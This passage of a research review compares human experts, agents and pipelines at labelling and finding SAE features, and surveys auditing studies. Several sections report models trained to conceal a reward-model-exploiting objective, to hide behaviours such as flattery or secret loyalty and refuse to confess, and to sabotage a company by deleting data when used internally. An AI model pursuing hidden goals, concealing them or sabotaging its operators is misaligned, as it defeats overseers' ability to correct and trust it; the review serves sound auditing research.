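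### Experts, agent and pipeline on 27 features

The human experts used Neuronpedia's testing and steering tools and wrote their labels to meet the five requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sets of machine labels and served as the judge.

| | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
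| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The summary of Parkhamchuk and Payne's post lists scores of 58% for people, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This overstates the gap because the 58% is a detection score, while the other two are averages over all three measures. People trailed the agent by 23 points on detection and by 14 points on the three-measure average.

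The sample is small, but the experts' result is unlikely to be bad luck. If the three methods were equally good and each had a one-in-three chance of winning any feature, the experts would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning one or none of 27. However, a habit of wording that the experts share could lower all their scores, and testing more features wouldn't reveal that. The two-point difference between the agent and Delphi is too small to mean much.

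People did almost as well as the machines on the embedding measure, which requires no decision from a judge, and fell behind only on the two measures where a judge uses the label to answer yes or no.

### "So far"

One feature fires on the phrase "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label scored 59%. It described the feature as activating on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

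If the test used Delphi's usual 200 passages, half of which activate the feature, the judge got 195 right with the short label and 118 with the long one. Every passage that contains "so far" fits both labels, so a judge that applied the long label correctly would accept everything it had accepted before, plus any passage with "thus far" or "to date". Those extra passages would lower the score only if they didn't activate the feature, and a drop this large would require 77 of the 100 non-activating passages to contain one of these two fairly uncommon phrases. That is practically impossible in ordinary text, so the judge must have misapplied the long label.

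It may have accepted passages just because they contained the single words "so" or "to", which are very common. If it recognised all 100 activating passages but also accepted 82 of the 100 others, it would score (100 + 18) / 200 = 59%. Or it may have become too strict. Accepting only 18 of the activating passages and none of the others would also score 59%. A person would have little trouble with either label, and would learn more from the long one.

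Another human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative label would score about 50% on a balanced test. Reversing all the judge's answers would have raised these scores to 69.5% and 73.5%, so the label did carry information, but the judge used it backwards. The label itself does not seem to have been backwards, since Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate when they tested it by hand.

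A third label described the feature as anticipating a next token to do with applications. It scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Detection measures how well a label identifies the passages that activate a feature, so it is a poor test of a label about the next token. Such labels can't explain most of the 27-point gap between the experts and Delphi on detection. If about 15% of the 27 features were of this kind and the experts lost 30 points on each, that would account for 4 or 5 points.

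### Worse labels or a bad test

The experts' labels may have scored lower because they really were worse. People read a label to learn when a feature fires, and a label too complicated for a language model to apply may also be too complicated for a busy researcher. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the human labels better meet their five requirements, but the experts wrote the labels to meet those requirements. Ratings from blind raters with no stake in the criteria would be more convincing.

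The other reading is that the scoring penalizes careful labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A careful person adds qualifications to cover the noise, and these confuse the judge. The "so far" label fits this account, but the account also implies that people should do relatively well on simple features, and they didn't. On the five features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, people averaged 70.0% and Delphi 89.5%. That gap is slightly larger than the one on the five most diffuse features (59.5% against 76.2%). The experts' wording seems to be as much of a problem as the noisy features.

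Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that all three methods are near a ceiling set by the SAE, since a feature that mixes several patterns has no good one-sentence description. Their own results count against this, because a simple script that tried several labelling strategies on each feature and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. People's low scores aren't evidence of a ceiling either, since they were far below those of the other two methods.

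Humans did better in earlier comparisons. In 2023, OpenAI said that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. In 2024, Choi and colleagues reported that their pipeline matched a human expert on automated metrics. EleutherAI, which designed the detection and fuzzing tests, compared one person's labels for 35 features with models' labels for 350 and found them similar. But it warned that people don't always write labels to maximise scores on these tests, and that evaluating the labels people prefer may require other measures.

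The expert in Choi and colleagues' study checked each draft against the score and did as well as the machine, while Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote to satisfy a list of requirements and scored far below it. The studies used different models and metrics, so this isn't proof, but it is what one would expect if the scores partly measure skill at writing for the judge. The second reading is more likely to explain most of the gap, though it is certain only for a few features, most clearly "so far".

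### Four agents that beat their baselines

Other teams have reported mixed results on whether iteration improves an agent's labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent explaining circuits did about as well as a one-pass baseline. But *SAGE*, *Multi-shot AutoInterp* and *From Input to Output*, which introduced the DAFI agent, all report gains on SAE features. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on ordinary neurons, using a system that splits a draft explanation into separate conditions, groups those with similar meanings, and refines a description of each group.

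| Study | What the agent labelled | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | 120 features in Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-OSS-20B | Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5 | Generative accuracy | 0.30 to 0.59 |
| | | | Simulation correlation | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| *Multi-shot AutoInterp* | SAE features that are hard to interpret | Existing automated methods | Prediction accuracy | 7.7% higher |
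| Liu and colleagues | 2,400 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B | The same system without refinement | Simulation correlation | 0.05 to 0.10 higher |
| *From Input to Output* | 100 features in Gemma 2 2B | SAGE | Input score | 78.3% to 91.4% |
| | | Token Change, a one-pass method | Output score | 27.8% to 66.7% |

The figures for SAGE are averages over the four layers tested in each of the three models. All the gains are over automated methods, not over people. Two of the studies do involve human judgement in other ways. For *From Input to Output*, two of the researchers rated 40 of DAFI's explanations without seeing its scores. One agreed with its automatic pass or fail decisions on 38 of them, and the other on 37. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes a feature that the researchers at first found opaque, until an agent worked out that it responds to conceptual parallelism.

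### What the different tests reward

*SAGE*'s largest gains are in generative accuracy. To measure this, a language model writes sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the feature's top ten examples. On layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.67.

One of SAGE's corrections shows why the gains are so much larger in generative accuracy than on detection-like tests. A Neuronpedia-style label for a Qwen feature read "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". Suppose a detection test used 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, 10 of which contained some other negative contraction. The broad label would still score 95%, because the judge would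 be wrong only about those 10. If a model wrote ten sentences from that label and only two used "can't", generative accuracy would be 20%. The narrow label would score close to 100% on both tests, so the correction would raise the detection score by about 5 points and generative accuracy by about 80.

Generative accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it can't detect a label that is too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". If the label mentions only "don't", the sentences written from it would all still activate the feature. Agents that write overly specific labels, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's did, would lose little on this test.

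SAGE's labels can also be hard to read. Its full description of the "can't" feature includes the phrase "localized, orthography/punctuation/newline robust", which would probably fail Parkhamchuk and Payne's clarity requirement.

Three of the four agents also optimized for the measure used to grade them. SAGE accepts a hypothesis when text written from it activates the feature, which is nearly the definition of generative accuracy. Liu and colleagues' system writes eight candidates in each of up to five rounds and keeps the one with the best simulation score, so some improvement in that score was almost guaranteed. DAFI checks its own scores after each round and tries to raise whichever is too low. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but it makes the gains weaker evidence of how well the labels would do on a test the agent hadn't used to write them.

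A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a better description. One Llama neuron responds to Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. An American reader would probably notice that these are all college towns. The older pipeline came close, describing them as US cities that appear near the name of a university or state. Liu and colleagues' system produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla" anywhere, towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. If the third were accurate, the other two would be unnecessary.

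### Near misses

*From Input to Output* uses a stricter test. A model reads the label and writes some sentences that should activate the feature and some near misses that shouldn't. The input score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

where *A* is the share of the first group that activates the feature and *B* is the share of near misses that doesn't. This average is low if either share is low. SAGE's labels got 84.6% and 72.8%, for a score of 78.3%, so more than a quarter of the near misses set the feature off. DAFI's got 91.6% and 91.2%.

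This test might have reversed the result for "so far". Given the short label, a model could easily write near misses containing "thus far" and "to date", which would activate the feature if the human label is right. If half of the near misses did so and every other prediction was correct, the short label would score 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 67%. The human label would score 100%, provided that the model writing the sentences interpreted that label more accurately than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

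Refinement accounts for only part of DAFI's lead over SAGE. DAFI's first drafts scored 82.1%, already higher than SAGE's finished labels, and refinement added 9.3 points.

The output score had to be revised before it was reliable. The first version counted how many of a feature's ten most promoted tokens matched the label, and vague labels scored well because they matched everything. The researchers then added a penalty for labels that also match the tokens the feature suppresses.

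Output effects may matter for many more features than Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit suggests. Among 215 DAFI features with good descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% responded to one thing and promoted another. One responds to tourism and promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Parkhamchuk and Payne's figure of about 15% counts only features that are *better* described by their output, so the two figures don't conflict. But for most of these 215 features, a method that labels only the input misses what they promote, and so does a score that tests only the input.

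### Different models, different features

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, while *SAGE* used GPT-5 and DAFI used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A weak model might run the experiments properly and still fail to learn from them. There is some support for this in the results from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, whose revisions ranked first more often with stronger models. Model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Haklay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the best models available, and found no consistent gain.

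More rounds might not have helped Haiku. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that most of their improvement came in the first one or two revisions, and Liu and colleagues' scores levelled off after about five. An agent that runs much longer also has more chances to abandon a good answer.

The results also depend on which features are tested. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* measured its gain on features that are difficult to interpret, where a first guess is likely to be wrong. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, Delphi already averaged 85.1% on detection across the 27 features, which left an agent little room to improve. Yet their agent beat Delphi only on the simplest group of features and trailed it by 2 to 4 points on the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if agents helped most on hard features. Three of the four groups had only five features each, so this pattern could easily be due to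 chance.

### What a fair contest would need

Agents and experts should have the same access to the score while they work, and they should write to the same length. Each could submit a one-sentence label for people skimming a page and a longer description that includes the exceptions, and the judges could score the two separately. An expert would then have no reason to add "thus far" and "to date" to a label that works better without them.

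Someone who has seen neither label should write the test sentences, including the near misses. In DAFI's test, the sentences depend on the label, so each label in effect determines how it is tested. The passages should cover the whole activation range, and a steering test should check any description of what the feature promotes. It would also help to include some features whose correct descriptions the organisers already know, as Rott Shaham and colleagues did for image networks by building artificial neurons.

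The judges should include models other than the one that wrote the labels. *From Input to Output* had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat DeepSeek's judgements, and the two models agreed on 87.1% of the pass or fail decisions about output descriptions. People who know the subject should also judge, by using each label to predict where the feature fires without knowing who wrote the label. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which relied on crowd workers, warns that such raters may prefer simple descriptions to complex ones that require expertise.

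The contest would need more than 27 features to settle a close result. If the difference between the two labels' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across features, it would take about 125 features to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points. An expert spending ten minutes on each feature would need about 21 hours, and several experts should label the same features so that one person's style doesn't decide the outcome. Labeling the 125 features with the agent would cost between $49 and $213 at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices.

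A group of experts who start from the agent's draft and its log would be a useful addition. The agent's wrong labels were mostly too specific, and an expert can often catch this by typing in a few test sentences.

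## Whether agents find the features that matter

All of the labelling contests began with a feature that someone had already chosen. A person who browses has to choose the features, usually without knowing what they are looking for. Writing a good label mostly requires running the right tests, but noticing that a feature is odd enough to test requires some sense of what is normal in a model.

The size of the catalogues makes this hard for both people and agents. Suppose ten features in a layer of 131,072 would teach a researcher something important. A researcher who opened 48 random pages a day would need about 250 working days, on average, to find the first. An agent could screen every page, but if it flagged all ten along with 1% of the others, the researcher would still have to pick out the ten from about 1,300 other features. People who browse successfully must therefore be choosing good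 places to start and good links to follow, and an agent would need to do something equivalent.

Most tests of agents are easier than this, because the researchers name a concept and the agent only has to find the feature that represents it.

### Searching for a named concept

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents 20 tasks of this kind in *SAEScientist-Bench*. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and had to pick one of the 131,072 SAE features in a layer of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The agent wrote its own test passages and used a tool to either list the features that responded most strongly or measure the responses of specific candidates. It decided when to stop testing and submit its answer.

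The researchers compared each submission with a reference feature chosen by experts, using three scores. The first measures how prominent the feature is when the model reads passages that express the concept:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *r*_f is the average position of the agent's feature when all 131,072 features are sorted by activation, and *r*_exp is the average position of the expert feature. A score of 100 means that the two average positions are equal, and a score of 50 means that the agent's feature is on average three times as far down the list as the expert feature.

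The second score measures how well the feature separates the concept from controls, including near misses such as an English passage about Portuguese:

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

AUROC is the probability that a random passage expressing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random control does.

For the third score, a judge model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept shows in what Gemma writes:

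$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\; T_{\text{feature}} - T_{\text{control}})$$

*T*_feature is the average rating with the feature turned up. *T*_control is the average rating without steering or after a push of equal size in a random direction, whichever is higher. Multiplying by 25 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score is the plain average of the three.

| Score | Expert features | Best agent | Weakest agent |
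|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 46.92 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 83.36 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 20.54 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 50.27 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |

The agents came close to the experts at separating a concept from controls. Kimi K3's features put the right passage above the control about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the expert features. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the experts checked most of their choices on the passages the benchmark later used for scoring, which the agents never saw.

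When used for steering, the best agent's features raised the judge's rating by about 1.3 points out of 4, while the expert features raised it by 2.3. The agents couldn't test steering while they searched, so they had to choose features without seeing how well they steered. But the experts also seem to have picked most of their features by what activates them, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The scoring procedure may account for part of it. Expert features were steered at a preset strength, while the agents' features first had to pass a check for garbled output, which could force weaker steering.

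#### Seeing the right feature and passing it over

The agents usually came across the expert's feature but often did not submit it. Claude Opus 5 encountered it in at least 57 of its 60 runs but submitted it in only 25. In 27 other runs, it tested the feature but chose another. Claude Sonnet 5 submitted the feature in 24 runs, and in 21 runs it had the feature in its list of candidates but never tested it. Both models had been told what to look for, and retrieval was evidently not the bottleneck for either.

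Some of the agents' tests were very good. While looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 found a candidate that scored 32.92 on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, realised that the feature was responding to the letters, and chose the expert's feature instead. But on the Portuguese task, it designed the right control, an English translation of its Portuguese passage, and ignored the result. It submitted a feature that had scored 3.81 on the Portuguese and 4.50 on the English.

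Agents that chose a different feature from the expert's weren't always wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the passages perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.75 against 85.00). Its overall score was only 64.2 because it responded weakly and had an average position of about 643, compared with 13 for the expert's. But in one of Sol's own tests, the expert's feature fired more strongly on an English description of Portuguese (33.67) than on a passage in Portuguese (20.96), while Sol's didn't fire on the English at all. Someone who wanted to detect only text written in Portuguese might reasonably prefer Sol's feature.

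So the benchmark partly measures agreement with one expert's answer. Tan and colleagues suggest allowing several reference features in future versions. They found that the agents' ranking correlated strongly (0.80) with a general index of model ability, so newer models would probably do better.

### Comparing groups of prompts

An agent can also begin with examples instead of a concept. The discovery half of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, called FeatureFinder, borrows a method that biologists use to find the genes that distinguish one type of cell from another. It works in five steps:

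1. The agent assembles groups of prompts, such as 500 in each of several languages, runs them through the model and records how strongly every feature responds to every prompt.
2. It rescales these activations, compresses them to at most 200 dimensions, and links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours. A clustering algorithm then looks for communities in this graph.
3. For each group and each feature, a rank-sum test checks whether activations tend to be higher inside the group than outside it.
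4. The program corrects for the number of tests and discards features whose difference is statistically reliable but too small to matter.
5. A language model reads the remaining candidates and rejects those that don't seem specific to the group or relevant to it.

The rank-sum test counts the pairs of prompts, one from inside the group and one from outside, in which the inside prompt has the higher activation. Dividing that count by the number of pairs gives

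$$\frac{U}{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}} = \text{AUROC}$$

which is the quantity behind the activation score in *SAEScientist-Bench*. The correction matters because thousands of features take the test at once. With a threshold of 0.001 and no correction, 16,000 irrelevant features would produce about 16 false discoveries.

In a trial with 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, the graph grouped the prompts by language more accurately than two standard clustering methods did. Its agreement with the true labels was 0.315, compared with 0.130 and 0.118 for the other methods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still put many prompts in the wrong cluster.

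Most of the selection happened in the last step, where the language model kept 69 of the 8,353 candidates that the statistics had produced across five language families. For Semitic languages it kept 6 of 3,394. The same procedure yielded 13 features for mathematics, Python code and harmful requests in three layers. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando confirmed that the surviving features fire more on their own category than on random text, which is unsurprising because FeatureFinder had selected them for nearly that property. They don't report how many good features the language model discarded.

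A better check came from a small model trained on Python code, in which other researchers had already identified four important neurons by hand. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes, where the manual analysis had taken about a day. One of the neurons it missed fires on both single and double quotation marks. The prompts were sorted into single-quote and double-quote groups, so a neuron that responded to both did not distinguish them and the test passed over it. (The other miss had a more technical cause: the program measured activations at a different point in the network.)

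That neuron mattered to the circuit, and the people who traced the circuit noticed it. FeatureFinder can find only distinctions that someone built into the groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando accept this limit and leave discovery without labelled groups to future work.

### Retrieval without a catalogue

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, do without SAE features altogether. Their agent, HARP, has a database of 26 million activations from ordinary documents, each stored with the text around it. Given an unfamiliar activation **a**, but not the text it came from, HARP retrieves the most similar entries and looks for a common theme. If most of them concern music, it averages those entries into a direction for music, or subtracts the average of some counterexamples to sharpen it:

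$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{v}}_+ - \bar{\mathbf{v}}_-}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{v}}_+ - \bar{\mathbf{v}}_- \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u}$$

The second formula removes the music component from the activation. HARP then searches the remainder, **a**′, and may find a weaker theme that the music component had masked, such as awards or record charts. Each direction **u** also works as a probe, because its product with a new activation measures how much of the concept is present.

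Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with SAEs and with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept, all controls (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a named concept, near misses only (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guessing a secret word the model was trained not to state | 73% | 80% | 51% |
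| Guessing the gender a model assumes its user to have | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The paper's summary lists secret elicitation among HARP's wins, but the oracle did better on the secret words. HARP still reached 73% with a single search of its database, which suggests that much of the oracle's information can be looked up.

The results are weaker evidence against agents that use SAEs. For discovering concepts and guessing secrets, the SAE baseline was a fixed procedure that picked out the top features and had a language model read their labels, although the summary mentions "SAE-based agents". Unlike HARP, the baseline couldn't revise its guesses. In the detection test, the concepts were the automated labels of SAE features, so a label that was too broad would have made its feature look like a worse detector than it was.

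One of HARP's tasks comes closer to browsing because the agent had no named concept to look for. It received the average activation of a passage, either a summary of a US congressional bill or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and had to list the passage's five main concepts. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that HARP's lists covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those of the trained methods. HARP did badly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal documents. The researchers added some, which was easy but required them to know what was missing.

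The judge scored these lists against the passage or against people's notes on it. An agent could therefore get full marks by working out what the text was about, which anyone could learn by reading it. If the activation also contained something surprising about the model, such as a suspicion that the passage came from a test, the agent would have earned no credit for mentioning it. Balasubramanian and Feizi call for benchmarks that require insights retrieval can't provide.

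### Neurons chosen for a purpose

The Claude agent that chose neurons for Shone and Dunlap could use each neuron's top passages to see what makes it fire. It could also read off what the neuron contributes, because each neuron adds a single fixed vector to the model's running state. A simple similarity search did some of the choosing, so it is hard to tell how much the agent's judgement added.

Shone and Dunlap's auditing work bears more directly on noticing. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models that had been deliberately corrupted in training, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built methods that uncover it from the model's weights.

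This comparison gives an auditor a shortlist of neurons that have changed, without anyone naming a concept first. The researchers also found that fine-tuning tends to reuse functions the neurons had already acquired in pretraining, so an existing description may still help explain a neuron after it has changed. However, the method needs a clean earlier version of the model, and anything strange already in that version would look normal.

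### The hidden-objective game

Both people and agents have tried to find a model's hidden objective. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models while concealing that this was its objective. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the objective. Agents later attempted an adapted version of the task on a different model. Those with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data.

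The human teams seem to do much better than the agents, but the comparison is loose. With only four teams, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team of researchers also puts in far more effort than one run of an agent. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the model the human teams audited, so a fairer comparison is now possible.

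### AuditBench and the unused tools

Testing on a single target can favour whichever tool suits it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They taught some models the behaviour by example and others through invented documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess.

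The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Three tricks for getting a model to reveal itself, such as writing the opening words of its reply for it, made no difference when the agent applied them by itself. When a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the same tricks, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

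Tools that look inside the model did worse than these. They helped somewhat with the easier targets, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. SAEs helped little on any type of target. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

The SAE features may still have contained useful clues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence and still not help the agent, mainly because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or saw the evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. The last two are roughly failures to notice what a good researcher would, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might notice more.

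The design of the SAE tool probably also hid some features from the agent. The tool recorded the features active on 50 generic prompts, then discarded every token where a language model judged that the active features had no common theme. This removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove the one odd feature among many ordinary ones that a person browsing would have noticed.

Generic prompts also might never activate the relevant features. For a newer set of targets, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models generally did this only when the company was using them internally, so an auditor who looked at features on unrelated prompts might find nothing unusual.

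### Noticing without being asked

None of these tests measures whether an agent would notice something unprompted. *SAEScientist-Bench* gives the agent the concept, and FeatureFinder needs groups that are already divided by some distinction. HARP chooses its own concepts, but only from an activation that someone has given it. In *AuditBench*, every target has a hidden behavior, and the researchers tell the agent so.

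Being told that something is hidden helps an investigator considerably. An investigator who knows this will keep going after an hour of dull results and treat a slightly odd reply as a clue. The human teams in Anthropic's game had a similar advantage, since they knew they were looking for something concerning. The benchmark also has no penalty for false alarms. Because the agent must always offer ten guesses, it would make ten false accusations against an ordinary model, and a successful run may contain nine.

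Professional researchers don't usually find features by open-ended browsing either. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, by Der, Kamath and Thompson, describes the usual practice at Anthropic, where researchers come across a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, then look at which important features were active in it. These features often represent something more general, such as distress. The researchers notice the worrying behavior while reading transcripts, before they open a feature page.

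The *Neuron Persona Library* comes closest to an automated search with no target. It asked Qwen3-8B who it was while changing one neuron's activation at a time. Claude Haiku 5.5 compared each reply with the model's normal answer and rated its weirdness from 0 to 10. The library keeps 78,121 of the 884,736 replies, which visitors can search and sort with the weirdest first.

Weirdness is a useful proxy for how interesting an answer to "Who are you?" is, because everyone knows what a normal answer looks like. It would work less well for a feature page. The Titanic neuron fired just before "boat", which looked like noise until Cammarata understood it. An agent that ranked features by weirdness would probably have sent him thousands of others that really were noise. Goodfire's Scribe also searched without a named target, but its best-known find had already been discovered.

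A direct test would give people and agents the same catalogue and the same number of hours, and ask them, without a target, to report anything they thought worth knowing. Other researchers, unaware of who had written each report, could then check whether each finding was correct and new to them. Some of the models should have nothing planted in them, so that false discoveries count against whoever reports them. None of these studies tested people in this way either. The evidence that people are good at this kind of open-ended search consists mostly of individual successes like Cammarata's, with no record of how many hours people spent browsing without finding anything useful.

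## Whether automation copies or multiplies label errors

People usually read a feature's label first, and an agent searching a catalogue may read nothing else. Automation copies an error when it repeats a mistake from people or earlier labels. It multiplies errors when it makes them more frequent or makes each one more damaging.

To tell whether automation copies or multiplies label errors, it is more useful to ask whether the error rate rises, and what people and agents then do with the labels, than to count wrong labels. The count alone doesn't settle the question because it grows with the number of features labeled. If people and a pipeline both mislabel 5% of features, a person who labels 100 leaves 5 wrong labels, while a pipeline that labels a million leaves 50,000. But the pipeline also produces 950,000 correct labels that nobody would otherwise have written.

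### Mistakes that begin with the examples

Researchers were misreading top examples before language models wrote any labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined one neuron in an early Google language model on several collections of text. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have written a confident label that failed on the other two.

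The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a neuron had selected them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions. Even among sets of sentences drawn at random, both annotators found a pattern in 14%, and one of the two did in another 38%. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections they used.

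Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the individual numbers in the model's final summary of a sentence, not hidden units in an MLP layer. There was less reason to expect these numbers to be more meaningful than random directions, so the result doesn't show that MLP neurons or SAE features are meaningless. The warning about relying on a single corpus still applies, because a pipeline usually draws its examples from one. A language model that reads those examples is likely to make the same mistake as a person, in which case automation copies the error.

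Top examples also can't show where a feature fails to fire. If every passage on a page is a harmful request, the obvious label is "harmful requests", and someone might use the feature to detect such requests without knowing that it misses most of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature fires on text that resembles its activating examples. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature.

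Their main test used an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, people compared them with the originals without knowing where they came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

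Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but could test only 2,061, because the others fired too rarely or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the examples. Even if none of the untested features had this problem, the whole SAE would contain roughly 8,000 high-scoring labels that cover at least twice as much text as their features respond to. A person reading the same page would probably make the same mistake. But average sensitivity fell in wider SAEs, so this kind of error may become more common as catalogues grow.

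Automation can add new errors when the labelling model is given less information than a person would have. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that contributes "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated label describes only when the neuron activates and doesn't mention John. Someone who also checked which tokens the neuron affects might have found the name, but they would have had to look carefully. The neuron contributes "John" when its activation is negative, so the name probably appears among the suppressed tokens.

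Describing what a neuron contributes would also help with the problem of different corpora, because the neuron's top passages depend on the corpus but the vector it contributes doesn't. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers.

### Findings that an agent already knows

An agent can also repeat a mistake from a paper in its language model's training data. Haklay and colleagues examined this possibility with an agent that explains circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers gave the agent the components of each circuit, and it had to work out what each component did and group those with similar functions.

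They used six circuits already explained in published papers. Two are for the indirect object task, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other four, the model chooses a plausible end year for a war, completes an acronym, recalls the colour of an object, or keeps track of what is in each box.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, wrote three to five hypotheses about a component and chose experiments to test them. It could check which tokens a head attended to and which words the head's output favoured, and could replace that output with one from another prompt to see what changed. It averaged about 14 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. The one-shot system ran the same kinds of experiment on ten fixed prompts and explained the results in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published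 ones.

The two systems did about equally well, and neither consistently matched the published explanations. Where they did match, it was unclear how much the experiments had contributed. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small without running any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number, with their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit.

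This was hard to spot from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of the explanations avoided the original paper's terminology, though one from the one-shot system called a head a "name mover". The recalled version also contained errors. Claude added two heads to a group that has only three in the published circuit, and GPT-5 attributed the work to Anthropic. An agent that relies on memory could therefore introduce new errors while appearing to reproduce an established finding.

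To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the researchers mixed real experimental results with shuffled ones:

$$\text{result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At α = 0 the results are entirely real, and at α = 1 they are entirely shuffled. The accuracy of both systems dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7. The noise would have made little difference if Claude had only been reciting the paper, so memory alone can't explain their performance. Below 0.7, the noise had little effect, either because the systems filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still recognisable.

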